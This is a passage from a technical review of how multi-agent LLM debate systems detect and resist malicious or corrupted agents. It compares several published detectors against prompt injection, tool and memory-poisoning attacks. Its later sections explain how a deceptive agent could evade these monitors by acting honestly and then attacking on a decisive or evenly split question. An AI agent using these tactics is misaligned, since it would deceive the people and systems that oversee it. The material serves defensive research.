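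The scores then determine how the agents work together. After some agents have reviewed each other's responses, the system chooses one agent as a donor and adds the donor's approach to reasoning to the other agents' standing instructions. The agents then revise their answers for up to three rounds. Each agent may read answers from only a few agents with higher scores than its own, so no agent reads the lowest-scoring agents' answers. The final answer comes from a vote over all the stages, in which the vote of each stage's leading agent counts 1.5 times.

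To test SAGE against misleading messages, Quamar and colleagues corrupted three randomly chosen agents in each group of nine running Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Each corrupted agent worked on the question normally, but before its response was shared, the experimenters' software replaced its final answer with a wrong one fixed in advance and added a line claiming that this conclusion was the most defensible. The groups answered 200 questions from each of five sets, in three runs.

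SelfOrg, an earlier system, also rebuilds its network every round and favours agents whose responses resemble the group's average. SAGE was more accurate than SelfOrg on all five datasets, with the largest leads on AQuA-RAT (5.8 points), a set of algebra word problems, and MATH (4.3 points), a set of competition problems.

These leads do not show that SAGE resists attacks better than SelfOrg, because SAGE already led by 6.5 points on AQuA-RAT and 5.6 on MATH in the main experiment, which had four agents and no corruption. Its lead was slightly smaller under corruption, but this difference may mean nothing because the two experiments differ in group size and in how they check answers. Still, a system that was much better at resisting corruption should have had a larger lead under corruption.

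The experimenters also corrupted the messages in a way that made the attackers unusually easy to score correctly. They altered what an agent shared but not its completions. The first 60% of a corrupted response is mostly sound reasoning towards the model's real answer, so the completion will usually reach that answer and contradict the false one. Each corrupted agent also had its own wrong answer, and on numerical questions these would rarely match, so the attackers had little agreement with anyone.

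Suppose four of the six honest agents are right, the other two each give a different wrong answer, and all six reproduce their answers when completing their responses.

| Agents | Agreement | Prefix consistency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four honest and right | 0.44 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Two honest and wrong | 0.11 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Three corrupted, as in the test | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Three attackers that share one wrong answer and argue for it consistently | 0.33 | 1 | 0.83 |

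The last row describes a different attack, in which attackers replace the corrupted agents. They would outrank the honest agents that made mistakes, and if only three honest agents were right, the attackers would tie with them for the highest score. The attackers would only need to agree on a wrong answer and write reasoning that leads to it, as prompted attackers in other studies already do. They would not need to know anything about the defence.

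Quamar and colleagues suggest that agreement and prefix consistency may limit the influence of corrupted messages, but their ablations do not test this because none removes either signal from the score. Without corruption, removing the rewritten instructions lowered average accuracy by 2.1 to 2.2 points, choosing the donor at random lowered it by 1.6, and voting only on the last round lowered it by 0.4 to 0.8. The lead over SelfOrg also does not show how often the corrupted agents received the lowest scores.

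A separate experiment comes closer to testing identification, although it involved weaker agents and no attackers. The group contained three agents each from Qwen2.5-1.5B, Ministral-3-3B and Phi-4-mini. The Ministral agents were the strongest and supplied 72% of the donors on GSM8K and 65% on MMLU, compared with the 33% expected from a random choice. The selection tended to favour the better model, although it had no information about which model that was. Peer review also affects the selection, so this result cannot be attributed to the two signals alone.

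One of the paper's examples shows why the review matters. Four agents translated a sentence into logical notation and answered A, D, C and C, where D was correct. Agreement alone would have favoured the two agents that answered C, which scored 0.5, over the correct agent, which scored 0.25. One of the agents that had answered C changed its answer when it compared its response with its peers', and it became the donor. After three rounds the group was split between C and D, but the vote over all stages chose D by 12.0 to 8.5.

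### Learning credibility from earlier questions

SAGE scores its agents from scratch on every question, whereas *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, by Ebrahimi and colleagues, carries each agent's credibility score over to the next.

Credibility scores carried over from earlier questions can protect an honest minority, which agreement on a single question can't do. Suppose three attackers each have a score of 0.2 and two honest agents each have a score of 0.9. In a simple weighted vote, the honest agents win by 1.8 to 0.6. But if all five start with a score of 0.5, the attackers win the first question by 1.5 to 1.0. The scores can recover from this only if contributions are judged against something other than the group's own answer. Otherwise, the attackers would gain credibility by winning, and the honest agents would lose it by disagreeing.

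Credibility scoring assumes that an agent's past behaviour predicts its next answer. This holds for an attacker that behaves badly from the start and for a faulty agent that is weak throughout, but not for an attacker that first builds trust by answering correctly. Even when the scores work, a low score does not show that an agent is malicious, because an honest agent running a poor model can earn the same score. This hardly matters for a vote, since both agents deserve less weight, but an operator deciding whether to remove an agent or investigate its owner would want to distinguish them.

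### Looking for agents that contradict themselves

Free-MAD gives extra points to an answer that an agent has just adopted. *Modal Logic Neural Networks* (Sulc and Naddour, 2025) instead treats repeated changes of position as a sign of a saboteur. In its test, six agents running the same language model, one of them a saboteur, negotiate a $50,000 budget over twelve rounds. There is no right answer to compare with, so the method checks only whether each agent's statements are consistent with one another.

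A separate model reads every message and estimates the probability that it supports the claim "the budget is fair" and the probability that it contradicts that claim. The method summarises these probabilities over the rounds for each agent. The summary for support gives a lower bound L on how strongly the agent holds the claim, and 1 minus the summary for contradiction gives an upper bound U. An agent that always supports the budget might have L = 0.9 and U = 1, while one that always opposes it might have L = 0 and U = 0.1. An agent that does both might score 0.9 for support and 0.8 for contradiction. This gives L = 0.9 and U = 0.2, which no single belief can satisfy because the lower bound is above the upper bound.

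The method turns this gap into a consistency score, 1 − max(0, L − U), which is 0.3 for the last agent and 1 for the other two. It then trains a table of trust weights, one for each pair of agents, so that inconsistent agents receive little weight from their peers. The agent that receives the lowest average weight is the suspected saboteur.

Sulc and Naddour tested this in three scenarios, with three runs of each of five language models, or 15 runs per scenario. For comparison, they gave the transcript to the model that ran the agents and asked it to name the saboteur. The table shows how many times out of 15 each method was right.

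| Scenario | Language model as judge | Support and contradiction scores alone | Scores plus trust weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saboteur changes sides openly | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Saboteur shifts politely, while an honest agent is loud | 3 | 13 | 12 |
| Saboteur's message accuses an honest agent | 5 | 15 | 15 |

These results measure identification, which few of the studies discussed so far do. They do not measure the quality of the group's decision, because the agents could settle on a bad budget even in a run where the method identifies the right culprit. The middle column is an unusually clear ablation showing that the trust weights add nothing to detection. Sulc and Naddour acknowledge that the advantage over the judge comes from the model that scores support and contradiction.

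In the second scenario, style misled the judge into picking the loud honest agent. The trust weights reduced this problem but did not remove it. In the run that Sulc and Naddour plot, the other agents' trust in the saboteur fell to 0.018 from round 4, while their trust in most honest agents stayed near 0.98. Trust in the loud agent settled at 0.59. Choosing the agent with the lowest trust still finds the saboteur, but flagging every agent below 0.7 would also flag the loud honest one.

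The third scenario shows an advantage of scoring each agent only on its own messages. A saboteur can accuse another agent of lying, but the accusation goes into the saboteur's record and leaves the accused agent's score unchanged. Neighbour agreement lacks this protection, because an attacker can lower an agent's agreement by persuading its neighbours to change their answers, even if the agent itself does nothing.

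The test has two limits. Sulc and Naddour designed the scenarios around a saboteur that contradicts itself. A saboteur that opposed the budget in every round would have a consistency score of 1 and escape detection, and the prompted attackers in many debate experiments also hold one position throughout. Every group also contained exactly one saboteur, and the method always flags one agent, so in a group with no saboteur it would always flag an honest agent.

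### Choosing how many rounds to remember

A score based on contradictions depends on how many past rounds it covers. In one of Sulc and Naddour's runs, the saboteur began to support the budget in round 9 and kept doing so. Trust in the saboteur stayed at 0.009 when the score covered all rounds, but recovered when it covered only the latest four. By round 12, those four were rounds 9 to 12, in which the saboteur's statements were consistent.

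Scoring all the rounds would keep the saboteur under suspicion until the end of the negotiation, but it would do the same to an honest agent that opposed a budget for eight rounds, heard a good argument and supported the budget from then on. The four-round window would clear both agents by round 12. No window can separate two agents with identical records, so the defender has to decide whether suspecting an honest agent or clearing a saboteur does more harm.

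A typical debate has one initial answer and two revisions, so a four-round window covers all of it. The choice between scoring recent rounds and scoring the full history matters in longer conversations and when scores carry over between questions. Dropping old evidence lets a faulty agent regain influence after its owner fixes it, but it also lets an attacker regain influence by behaving well for the length of the window.

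### Relying on confidence

Two other defences avoid peer agreement almost entirely. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes the first, CP-WBFT, which relies on each agent's confidence in its own answer. Each agent first compares its confidence with its neighbours' and adopts a more confident neighbour's answer. The group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters only breaks ties, so an answer held by one agent with a confidence of 0.95 beats an answer held by six agents with 0.90.

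Zheng and colleagues measure confidence in two ways. They ask each agent to state a number between 0 and 1 along with its answer, and they estimate confidence from the model's internal activations. For the second method, they average one layer's activations over the words of the answer and train a simple classifier to predict from that average whether the answer is right. On test questions, the classifiers were correct 84–85% of the time for GSM8K and 93–95% for XSTest, a test of whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests.

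The main experiments used one agent running a strong model and six running a weaker one. The paper calls the six Byzantine or malicious, although they were trying to answer correctly. The experiments on stated confidence used GPT-4o-mini as the strong model and GPT-3.5-turbo as the weak one. Those on the internal measure used Llama 3.1 8B as the strong model and Llama 3 8B as the weak one. Each task had only ten questions, chosen because strong models tended to get them right and weak models tended to get them wrong.

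An earlier experiment in the same paper used the same questions and GPT models without confidence scores, so it can serve as a rough baseline. The procedures also differ in another way, because agents in the earlier experiment exchanged answers over several rounds. The table shows how often the group answered correctly when six of the seven agents were weak, first in a fully connected network and then averaged over all seven network arrangements.

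| Questions and network | No confidence scores | Stated confidence | Internal measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, fully connected | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| GSM8K, average | 79% | 96% | 100% |
| XSTest, fully connected | 80% | 30% | 100% |
| XSTest, average | 50% | 29% | 100% |

Using stated confidence helped on mathematics in most networks, but on XSTest it was worse than using no defence. A model that wrongly refuses a harmless request may be just as confident as one that answers it, and the rule spreads the more confident answer. With a weak agent at the centre of a star network, the share of individual agents answering correctly on XSTest fell from 17% to 4% after they compared confidence. With only ten questions, each one changes a group result by 10 percentage points, but the drop from 80% to 30% in the fully connected network is probably too large to be chance.

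The success on GSM8K with 86% bad agents is also less surprising than it sounds. In the fully connected network with stated confidence, 70% of the agents' initial answers were right, so the supposedly Byzantine agents must have been right about 65% of the time even if GPT-4o-mini was always right. An ordinary majority vote would have succeeded on many of the questions.

The internal measure was tested under harder conditions. Exactly one seventh of the initial answers were right, as they would be if only the strong agent was right on each question, and the group still chose the right answer every time. Here accuracy does imply a kind of identification, because the rule had to rank the strong agent's answer above those of six others. But the rule identified the right answer, and the weak agents' only fault was giving wrong ones. The choice of questions may also have contributed to the perfect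 score. If the classifiers' errors on GSM8K were independent, they would judge all seven agents correctly on only about 31% of questions, although the rule only needs to rank the right answer first.

Both versions make strong assumptions about an attacker. Stated confidence works only if bad agents report it honestly. Suppose four honest agents answer A with a confidence of 0.9 and an attacker in a fully connected group answers B with a confidence of 1. All four honest agents adopt B in the first round, so the attacker wins unanimously, whereas an ordinary vote would have rejected B by four to one.

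The internal measure is harder to fake because the attacker would have to control its activations as well as its words. But the defender needs access to every model's activations, which is unrealistic when the agents belong to different companies. The measure also needs correct and incorrect answers for training. Zheng and colleagues used ordinary ones to train their classifiers, and an agent that knows the right answer and lies may not have the same internal pattern as one that is mistaken. Their experiments included no agents that lie in this way, so they don't show whether the classifiers would detect one.

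### Letting the receiver judge

In the other defence, Lee and colleagues' Self-Anchored Consensus, each receiver discards up to F of the neighbours that it scores below itself, starting with the worst. Unlike W-MSR, the method keeps an answer that seems better than the receiver's own, however different the two are.

In one of Lee and colleagues' groups of seven, a strong agent's neighbours are three other strong agents, two weak ones and the adversary. Suppose the agent scores its own response 8 out of 10, the other strong agents' responses 9, 8 and 7, the weak agents' 5 and 4, and the adversary's 2. Four neighbours' responses score below 8, and with F = 3 the agent discards the lowest three, those from the weak agents and the adversary.

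One of the weak agents gives itself 4, the strong agents 9, 8, 8 and 7, the other weak agent 5 and the adversary 2. Only the adversary scores below 4, so the weak agent discards that response and reads the other five. Comparing each neighbour's score with the receiver's own thus makes strong agents selective and keeps weak agents open to correction. This is useful for temporary faults, since a weak agent that has adopted a good answer will receive a better score in the next round and can influence others again.

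The defence makes fewer assumptions about the attacker's behaviour than the others. It doesn't require the attacker to disagree with the majority, change its answer or report its confidence honestly. The attacker also can't defeat it by sending different messages to different neighbours, because each receiver judges the message it gets. The main requirement is that the receiver can recognise a wrong answer. Like W-MSR, the defence also needs a large enough F and a sufficiently robust network.

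If the adversary writes a convincing argument, the filter can discard an honest agent instead. Suppose the strong agent in the example gives the adversary 9 instead of 2. The adversary is now above the receiver's own score of 8 and stays in. The three lowest scores below 8 are then 7, 5 and 4, so the filter discards an honest strong agent. Even without an attacker, an honest agent with a mistaken answer can discard a correct neighbour by scoring it below itself.

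With F = 3, a receiver can discard responses from up to three neighbours per round even when every agent is honest and capable, so a discarded response is weak evidence that its sender is unreliable. An operator could count how many receivers discard each agent's responses over many rounds and investigate the agents with the highest counts, but an honest agent whose correct answers are hard to follow might also have a high count.

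Self-Anchored Consensus at least makes an attack harder than relying on stated confidence does. Under CP-WBFT, the attacker only needs to state higher confidence in its answer, whereas under Self-Anchored Consensus it has to produce a solution that another model rates above that model's own. A receiver can check the steps on mathematics problems and may find the error, but on questions about facts or common sense there may be no steps to check, and honest agents are easily persuaded.

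## Detectors that compare each agent with its network

The defence by Lee and colleagues requires a language model to read and score every message. Four detectors from 2025 use less computation by converting the messages into numbers and using a small trained model to find agents that do not fit in with the group. One needs examples of known attackers for training, two need only debates without attackers, and one trains on the debate it is monitoring.

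### A debate as a graph

These detectors use the directed graph of who sends messages to whom. Each agent is a node, each message is an edge, and the embedding of an agent's text serves as the node's features. Agents write new messages in every round, so a debate is a series of graphs, one per round.

Most of the detectors process these graphs with a graph neural network. Each layer combines a node's features with those of its neighbours, so after two layers the node's features also reflect its neighbours' neighbours. The detector can therefore use neighbour agreement by learning how closely an honest agent's message usually resembles the messages around it. This comparison covers whatever the embedding captures, including reasoning and tone as well as the answer. The detector can use self-stability only if it also receives the agent's earlier messages.

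### Distance from the neighbours' average

A simple anomaly score is the distance between an agent's embedding and the average embedding of its neighbours. In round 1 of the original five-agent example, with the group fully connected, agents 1, 2 and 4 answer A. Agent 3, which is honest but misled, and agent 5, the attacker, answer B. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. The first is 0 for answer A and 1 for answer B. The second is 0 for an ordinary writing style and 2 for an unusual one.

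If only the attacker writes in an unusual style, its embedding is (1, 2). Its neighbours are at (0, 0), (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0), which average to (0.25, 0). The attacker's score is its distance from this average, √(0.75² + 2²) = 2.14. The table gives this score for every agent in three cases.

| Agent | Attacker's style is unusual | All styles are the same | Agent 4's style is unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
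| 1 and 2, honest | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 3, honest, misled | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 4, honest, corrected | 0.71 | 0.50 | 2.06 |
| 5, attacker | 2.14 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

When all agents write in the same style, the score is exactly 1 minus neighbour agreement, and the attacker ties with the agent it misled. The attacker stands out in the first case only because of its writing style. In the third case, the same score singles out agent 4, which is honest and has just corrected its answer.

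Adding self-stability, measured by how far each embedding has moved since round 0, would not help here, because agents 3 and 4 have changed their answers and the attacker hasn't.

### Learning from known attackers

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a graph neural network on debates with known attackers. Each node's features come from all the agent's messages so far, and each edge's features summarise everything one agent has sent to another. After every round, the detector estimates the probability that each agent is an attacker and cuts the outgoing edges of those it flags, so other agents don't read their next messages.

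The network can learn something like self-stability from the earlier messages, although training does not require it to. The edge features ignore the order of the messages, so an agent that sends A, B, B has the same edge summary as one that sends B, B, A, even though the first changed its answer after one round and the second after two.

Wang and colleagues test three kinds of attack. In prompt injection, the attacker has standing instructions to spread misinformation. In a tool attack, built from a test set called InjecAgent, the attacker tries to get other agents to misuse their tools. In a memory attack, the experimenters put false records into an agent's memory, and the agent passes on conclusions drawn from them. This agent resembles a faulty agent more than a malicious one, although it counts as an attacker in the benchmark.

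The tests cover five language models and four network shapes: chain, tree, star and random. On average, 26% of agents gave wrong or malicious answers to CommonsenseQA questions in round 0. By round 3 the figure was 51% without a defence and 30% with G-Safeguard, so the detector stopped most of the spread. The average fall from cutting off flagged agents was 22 points on MMLU, 15 for memory attacks, 13 for tool attacks and 3 on GSM8K, where attackers misled few agents anyway. (The paper gives 16 for memory attacks because it prints one difference incorrectly.)

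With Claude 3.5 Haiku, tool attacks succeeded more often with the G-Safeguard defence than without it in all four network shapes, by 3 to 8 points. Cutting network edges may have removed messages that were helping the other agents resist, but Wang and colleagues do not test this.

A detector trained on groups of eight agents also worked on larger groups. In a group of 65, it lowered the share of wrong or malicious agents in round 3 from 51% to 12%. In groups of 20, 35, 50 and 80, the share fell from 23–27% to at most 4%.

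### Learning from ordinary debates

Labelled attackers are hard to obtain outside an experiment, and *BlindGuard* does without them. It trains on ordinary debates and creates artificial attackers by adding random noise to some agents' embeddings. For each agent, a small neural network combines the agent's own embedding, the average of its neighbours' embeddings and the average for the whole group into a new list of numbers, $z_i$. Training makes these lists similar for normal agents and different for the artificial attackers. With N agents, the anomaly score is

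$$s_i = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos(z_i, z_j)$$

where the cosine measures how similar two lists are. An agent that resembles the others gets a low score. This is neighbour agreement applied to the whole group, after some learned processing. The agent's own embedding covers only its current message, so the score includes no measure of self-stability.

XG-Guard, the detector in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, also trains without attackers. It embeds each token (a word or part of a word) as well as the whole message, because a few words in an otherwise ordinary response may reveal an attacker. It then averages all the agents' representations to get the theme of the conversation and scores each agent by its distance from that theme. During training, it learns to match agents with the theme of their own debate rather than that of another debate chosen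 at random. This teaches it to recognise off-topic messages, but an attacker can stay on topic while arguing for a wrong answer.

The attackers' words also contribute to the theme, so very distinctive words can pull the token-level average towards the attackers and make honest agents look like the outliers. XG-Guard checks whether the token scores and the whole-message scores tend to rise together. If they move in opposite directions, it reverses the token scores before adding them.

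*Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding* compares all three detectors in groups running GPT-4o-mini. The table gives averages over the four network shapes. The last four columns show the share of agents behaving maliciously or incorrectly after three rounds of communication.

| Attack | AUROC: G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | XG-Guard | No defence | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | XG-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
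| Prompt injection, CommonsenseQA | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 40.2% | 18.8% | 24.3% | 22.5% |
| Prompt injection, MMLU | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 36.8% | 18.2% | 21.7% | 20.6% |
| Prompt injection, GSM8K | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 15.4% | 7.9% | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| Tool attack, InjecAgent | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 41.4% | 7.2% | 15.0% | 7.3% |
| Memory attack, PoisonRAG | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 22.3% | 4.5% | 11.4% | 4.3% |
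| Memory attack, CommonsenseQA | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 25.1% | 5.4% | 14.4% | 2.1% |

XG-Guard performs almost as well as G-Safeguard without using any labels. The paper says the detector's AUROC exceeds 0.90 in every setting, but its results include 0.87 and 0.898 (rounded up to 0.90), both for prompt injection on CommonsenseQA.

The AUROC values seem to be calculated from the three agents that each detector flags, rather than from its full ranking. Nearly all of them change in steps of 0.0044, the amount that one misplaced flag would change the AUROC over 60 debates with eight agents, three of them attackers. If the values do come from the flags, the AUROC equals 0.2 plus 0.8 times the detection rate, and BlindGuard's 0.78 means that it caught about 72% of the attackers and that 28% of the agents it cut off were honest.

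### What a fall in attack success can hide

The share of misled agents can fall even when a detector is poor at finding the attackers. *BlindGuard* includes DOMINANT, a general-purpose graph detector, as a baseline. Against prompt injection on CommonsenseQA in a star network, DOMINANT had an AUROC of 0.38, worse than random guessing, but the share of misled agents still fell from 50% to 39%. Cutting off any three of eight agents leaves the rest with less to read, which can slow an attack even if most of the three are honest.

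Missed attackers also do more damage when the honest agents are easy to persuade. When groups ran the weaker Qwen3-8B in random networks, prompt injection misled 75% of agents without a defence, 46% with BlindGuard and 21% with G-Safeguard. *BlindGuard* describes the detector's AUROC as similar with Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, so the higher share of agents misled with Qwen3-8B is probably due more to that model's susceptibility than to worse detection.

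The paper also reports debates without attackers, in which accuracy stayed between 88% and 92% on one set of questions and between 98% and 100% on the other, with or without a defence. This suggests that the defences do little harm to the group's answers when there is no attacker, but it provides little evidence about how often they raise false alarms.

An operator who doesn't know the number of attackers can flag every agent whose score exceeds a threshold, instead of always flagging three. For BlindGuard, using a threshold gave similar results against prompt injection in three of the four network shapes. But against memory attacks, the share of misled agents rose from 9% to 15% in random networks and from 9% to 16% in star networks.

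### Attacks that were not in the training data

G-Safeguard's advantage depends on training it on the kind of attack it will face. *BlindGuard* trained it on prompt injection and tested it on memory attacks in CommonsenseQA. G-Safeguard's AUROC averaged 0.61, compared with 0.95 when the training data included memory attacks. By the same conversion, its detection rate fell from about 94% to 51%, while picking three agents at random would catch 37.5%. The BlindGuard detector, which trains on no attacks, averaged an AUROC of 0.76.

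This result suggests that G-Safeguard learned features specific to prompt injection. Both kinds of attacker push wrong answers on the same sort of question, so a detector that relied on disagreement with neighbours should have transferred better.

In another test, one of the three attackers acted as a decoy, writing something unrelated to the question before answering to draw the detector's attention away from the other two. In chain, star and random networks, the attackers misled 31–36% of agents without a defence, about 20% with G-Safeguard and 17–19% with BlindGuard. Both detectors therefore still reduced the share of agents misled, and the difference between them was small.

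### Adding change over rounds

*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) records the order of the rounds in a graph, where edges run from an agent in one round to the agents that read its message in the next. A graph neural network processes each round, and a transformer combines the rounds into a summary of the debate so far. The detector then uses that summary to try to reconstruct the embeddings of the latest messages and the connections between agents. An agent that it reconstructs badly gets a high anomaly score, and the system removes the agent with the highest score before the next round.

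GUARDIAN trains without labels on the earlier rounds of the debate it is monitoring, leaving out any agents it has already removed, so it doesn't need a separate set of attack-free debates. Answer stability and agreement with peers can affect the reconstruction only through what GUARDIAN learns. A sudden change of answer may be hard to predict from earlier rounds, but an attacker that repeats itself should be easy to predict unless its messages differ enough from those of the other agents.

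The main tests use four agents, one of them an attacker, and 100 questions from each set. The detection rate averaged above 80% across the experiments and peaked at 94.74%. Zhou and colleagues measure the defence's effect by the group's accuracy. With GPT-4o and one attacker, accuracy on MMLU was 70.2% in ordinary debate and 81.5% with GUARDIAN. But DyLAN, an existing multi-agent system with no special defence, reached 80.1%, so most of that gain did not require a detector. On the MATH problems, accuracy was 45.2% in ordinary debate, 72.1% with GUARDIAN and 70.3% with DyLAN.

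Removing one agent per round guarantees false alarms if the debate is long enough. In an example from the paper, GUARDIAN first removes the attacker and then an honest agent that had made a mistake. The last two agents agree on the right answer. If they had disagreed, neighbour agreement could not have shown which was wrong.

To test the value of earlier rounds, Zhou and colleagues also ran a version that looks only at the current round. With one attacker among four agents, the full version was more accurate in all nine combinations of model and question set, but only by 0.3 to 3.8 points. A test without attackers, using GPT-3.5-turbo on MATH, gave mixed results:

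| Number of agents | Current round only | All rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.2% | 55.1% |
| 4 | 49.3% | 56.2% |
| 5 | 51.3% | 51.2% |
| 6 | 51.6% | 47.2% |
| 7 | 53.2% | 45.5% |

Including earlier rounds raised accuracy in the smallest groups and lowered it in the largest. The full version lost almost 11 points between four agents and seven, although the paper describes GUARDIAN's performance as consistent across group sizes. These figures measure the accuracy of answers, so they don't show whether including earlier rounds made detection better or worse.

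### A later comparison

*SAIGuard* (2026) reran G-Safeguard, BlindGuard and XG-Guard with eight agents and three attacks per group. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the four network shapes.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | XG-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, GSM8K | 19.3% | 9.4% | 12.5% | 9.1% |
| Tool attack, InjecAgent | 54.1% | 18.1% | 28.1% | 17.5% |
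| Memory attack, PoisonRAG | 51.2% | 39.7% | 39.8% | 39.0% |
| Messages altered in transit, MMLU | 14.0% | 2.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

The detectors rank in much the same order as before, except on memory attacks, where all three appear to fail. This is probably because the measure includes the attackers' own answers. Three attackers make up 37.5% of a group of eight, so a defence that only isolates them could not push the measure much below that level. Accuracy under memory attacks supports this explanation, since it rose from 53% without a defence to 75–78% with the three detectors.

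In the last row, someone changes a message on its way from one honest agent to another, so there is no malicious agent to find. The detectors protect the group well, but every agent they cut off is honest.

SAIGuard checks messages before agents act on them. It adds a message to a simulated copy of the network, estimates how the agents' states would change and flags the message if the result differs too much from normal debates. It can then replace a malicious prompt with a harmless one or ask an honest sender to write its message again. The attack success rate averaged 5.4% with SAIGuard and 16.5% with XG-Guard. These figures are not directly comparable, because SAIGuard can prevent an agent from becoming an attacker, while the other detectors act only after the agent has written something.

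This rerun also doesn't settle how well the earlier detectors identify attackers, because it reports their attack success rates and accuracy but not their AUROC. The federated-learning paper did report AUROC, and found BlindGuard and XG-Guard close to random guessing. The earlier comparison reported AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.99. Chance can't explain a gap that large, so the detectors must be sensitive to some difference in the set-up.

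### Wording or behaviour

In ablations on PoisonRAG, *BlindGuard* found that detection got worse without either the neighbours' average or the whole group's average, and was worst without both. The paper also tested an untrained method that scores agents by the similarity of their text embeddings, with no information about who reads whom or what anyone wrote before. Against memory attacks on CommonsenseQA, the untrained method averaged an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.75 for the full detector. Against prompt injection the figures were 0.70 and 0.79, and in random networks the untrained method did slightly better.

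*SAIGuard* reports a similar result. Without the simulated communication, its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, fell only from 98.7% to 96.0%, so most of the information it needed was already in the messages.

For XG-Guard, the text matters even more at the level of single words. Without token-level evidence, its AUROC against prompt injection in a star network fell from 0.91 to 0.80. Against tool attacks, a simple average of the token and whole-message scores reached only 0.47, compared with 0.99 for the full method. XG-Guard marks phrases such as "should be accepted as accurate" and "find the personal details" as suspicious, and sometimes punctuation marks. The first phrase sounds like a scripted attacker following its instructions. An attacker that argued for the same wrong answer in plainer language would give the detector fewer suspicious phrases to find, and near-normal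 messages can defeat detectors based on embeddings.

Honest agents can also write unusually. In one example from *BlindGuard*, agents estimate the chance that a pupil will have to hand in homework. Some attackers escape detection by adding plausible remarks about substitute teachers. The detector also flags honest agents that use a different format or make an extra assumption. The main tests probably understate this problem because all the agents in a group run the same language model. In a group with agents from several companies, an honest agent might stand out just because it runs a different model.

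The scripted attackers also keep the same role throughout, so a detector can often recognise them from one message without learning how agents behave over time. A better test would have one model rewrite every message in the same style before the detector reads it, then compare how well the detector finds attackers that never change their answers and attackers that turn malicious halfway through. If the AUROC stayed high, the detector must be using the content of the arguments or the pattern of agreement and change, whereas a fall to 0.5 would mean that the earlier scores came from the wording.

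## What happens when an attacker behaves like an honest agent

An attacker that behaves more like the honest agents is harder to detect than a scripted one, and a standard result in statistics shows how much harder.

### A limit on every detector

Call everything a defender can see of an agent its record. This includes its answers in every round, its messages and the agents that received them. Write H(x) for the probability that an honest agent produces record x, and M(x) for the probability that a malicious agent does. The total variation distance between honest and malicious behaviour is

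$$d = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \left|M(x) - H(x)\right|$$

It is 0 if both kinds of agent produce every record equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same record.

A detector flags some set of records. Its detection rate is the sum of M(x) over that set, and its false alarm rate is the sum of H(x). The gap between the two rates is largest when the set contains exactly the records that malicious agents produce more often than honest ones, and the gap is then equal to d. For any detector, therefore,

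$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false alarm rate} \le d$$

Suppose d is 0.2 and the operator accepts a false alarm rate of 5%. The detector can then catch at most 25% of malicious agents. Among 100 malicious and 900 honest agents, it flags 45 honest agents and at most 25 malicious ones, so at most about 36% of its flags are correct.

Many detectors will do worse than this. Suppose the only difference is that attackers keep their initial answer 80% of the time and honest agents 60% of the time. The distance is again 0.2, but flagging every agent that keeps its answer would flag 60% of honest agents. To flag only 5% of them, the detector has to flag a random one in twelve of the agents that keep their answer, which catches only 6.7% of attackers. At that 5% rate, a detector could catch 25% of attackers only if some behaviour appeared in 25% of malicious records and 5% of honest ones.

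Self-stability and neighbour agreement are both summaries of the debate record, so they can't separate an attacker from an honest agent any better than the full record does. A better algorithm applied to the same record has the same limit. To do better, the defender needs new information, such as a test result, an answer key or the model's internal activations.

Watching the same agent for longer also helps. Suppose malicious agents show a telltale behaviour on 25% of questions and honest ones on 5%, independently on each question. A rule that flags any agent showing it on at least three of 20 questions catches 91% of malicious agents and flags 7.5% of honest ones. But if the attacker attacks on a random one in 20 questions and behaves honestly on the rest, the distance per question falls from 0.2 to 0.01. The distance over 20 questions is then at most 0.18, so a detector that flags 5% of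 honest agents catches at most 23% of such attackers.

### Does hiding cost the attacker its influence?

An attacker that copied honest agents completely would do no harm. If its answers, arguments and accuracy on every type of question matched an honest agent's, the group would be wrong no more often than if the attacker were honest.

Partial copying also weakens the attack. In the earlier Friedkin-Johnsen example with four honest agents of stubbornness 0.2, an attacker that never changes its belief raises the honest agents' belief in the wrong answer B to 0.5. If the attacker also has a stubbornness of 0.2, the honest agents' belief in B settles at 0.17. The attacker's own belief in B falls to 0.33, so it ends up answering A like everyone else.

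That is reassuring when an attacker has to persuade others over several rounds, but much less so when a single message decides the outcome. If the group votes on the answers in the last round, an agent that has been honest until then can change its answer without persuading anyone. The defender sees only one late change, and honest agents often make those too. Over a series of questions, an attacker may behave honestly on a hundred routine ones and then attack on an important one. In that case d is 0 until the attack, and no detector could have identified the attacker before it.

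A single vote matters most when the others are evenly split. Suppose four honest agents answer two-option questions, each with an independent 60% chance of being right. They split two to two on 35% of questions. With a fifth honest agent of the same accuracy, the majority vote is right 68% of the time. Suppose instead that the fifth agent is an attacker that knows the right answers and sees the other votes before voting. If the attacker votes wrong on every split and right on about 92% of the other questions, its accuracy is still 60%, but the group's falls to 48%.

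When the other four agents split two-two, the attacker's vote decides the majority. Neighbour agreement can't expose the attacker on these questions, because it agrees with exactly half its neighbours whichever side it takes. Its average agreement over all questions is at least 0.55, slightly above an honest agent's 0.52. A defender with an answer key could find the attacker, because it is wrong on every two-two split, while an honest agent is wrong on only 40% of them.

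### Trust earned before the attack

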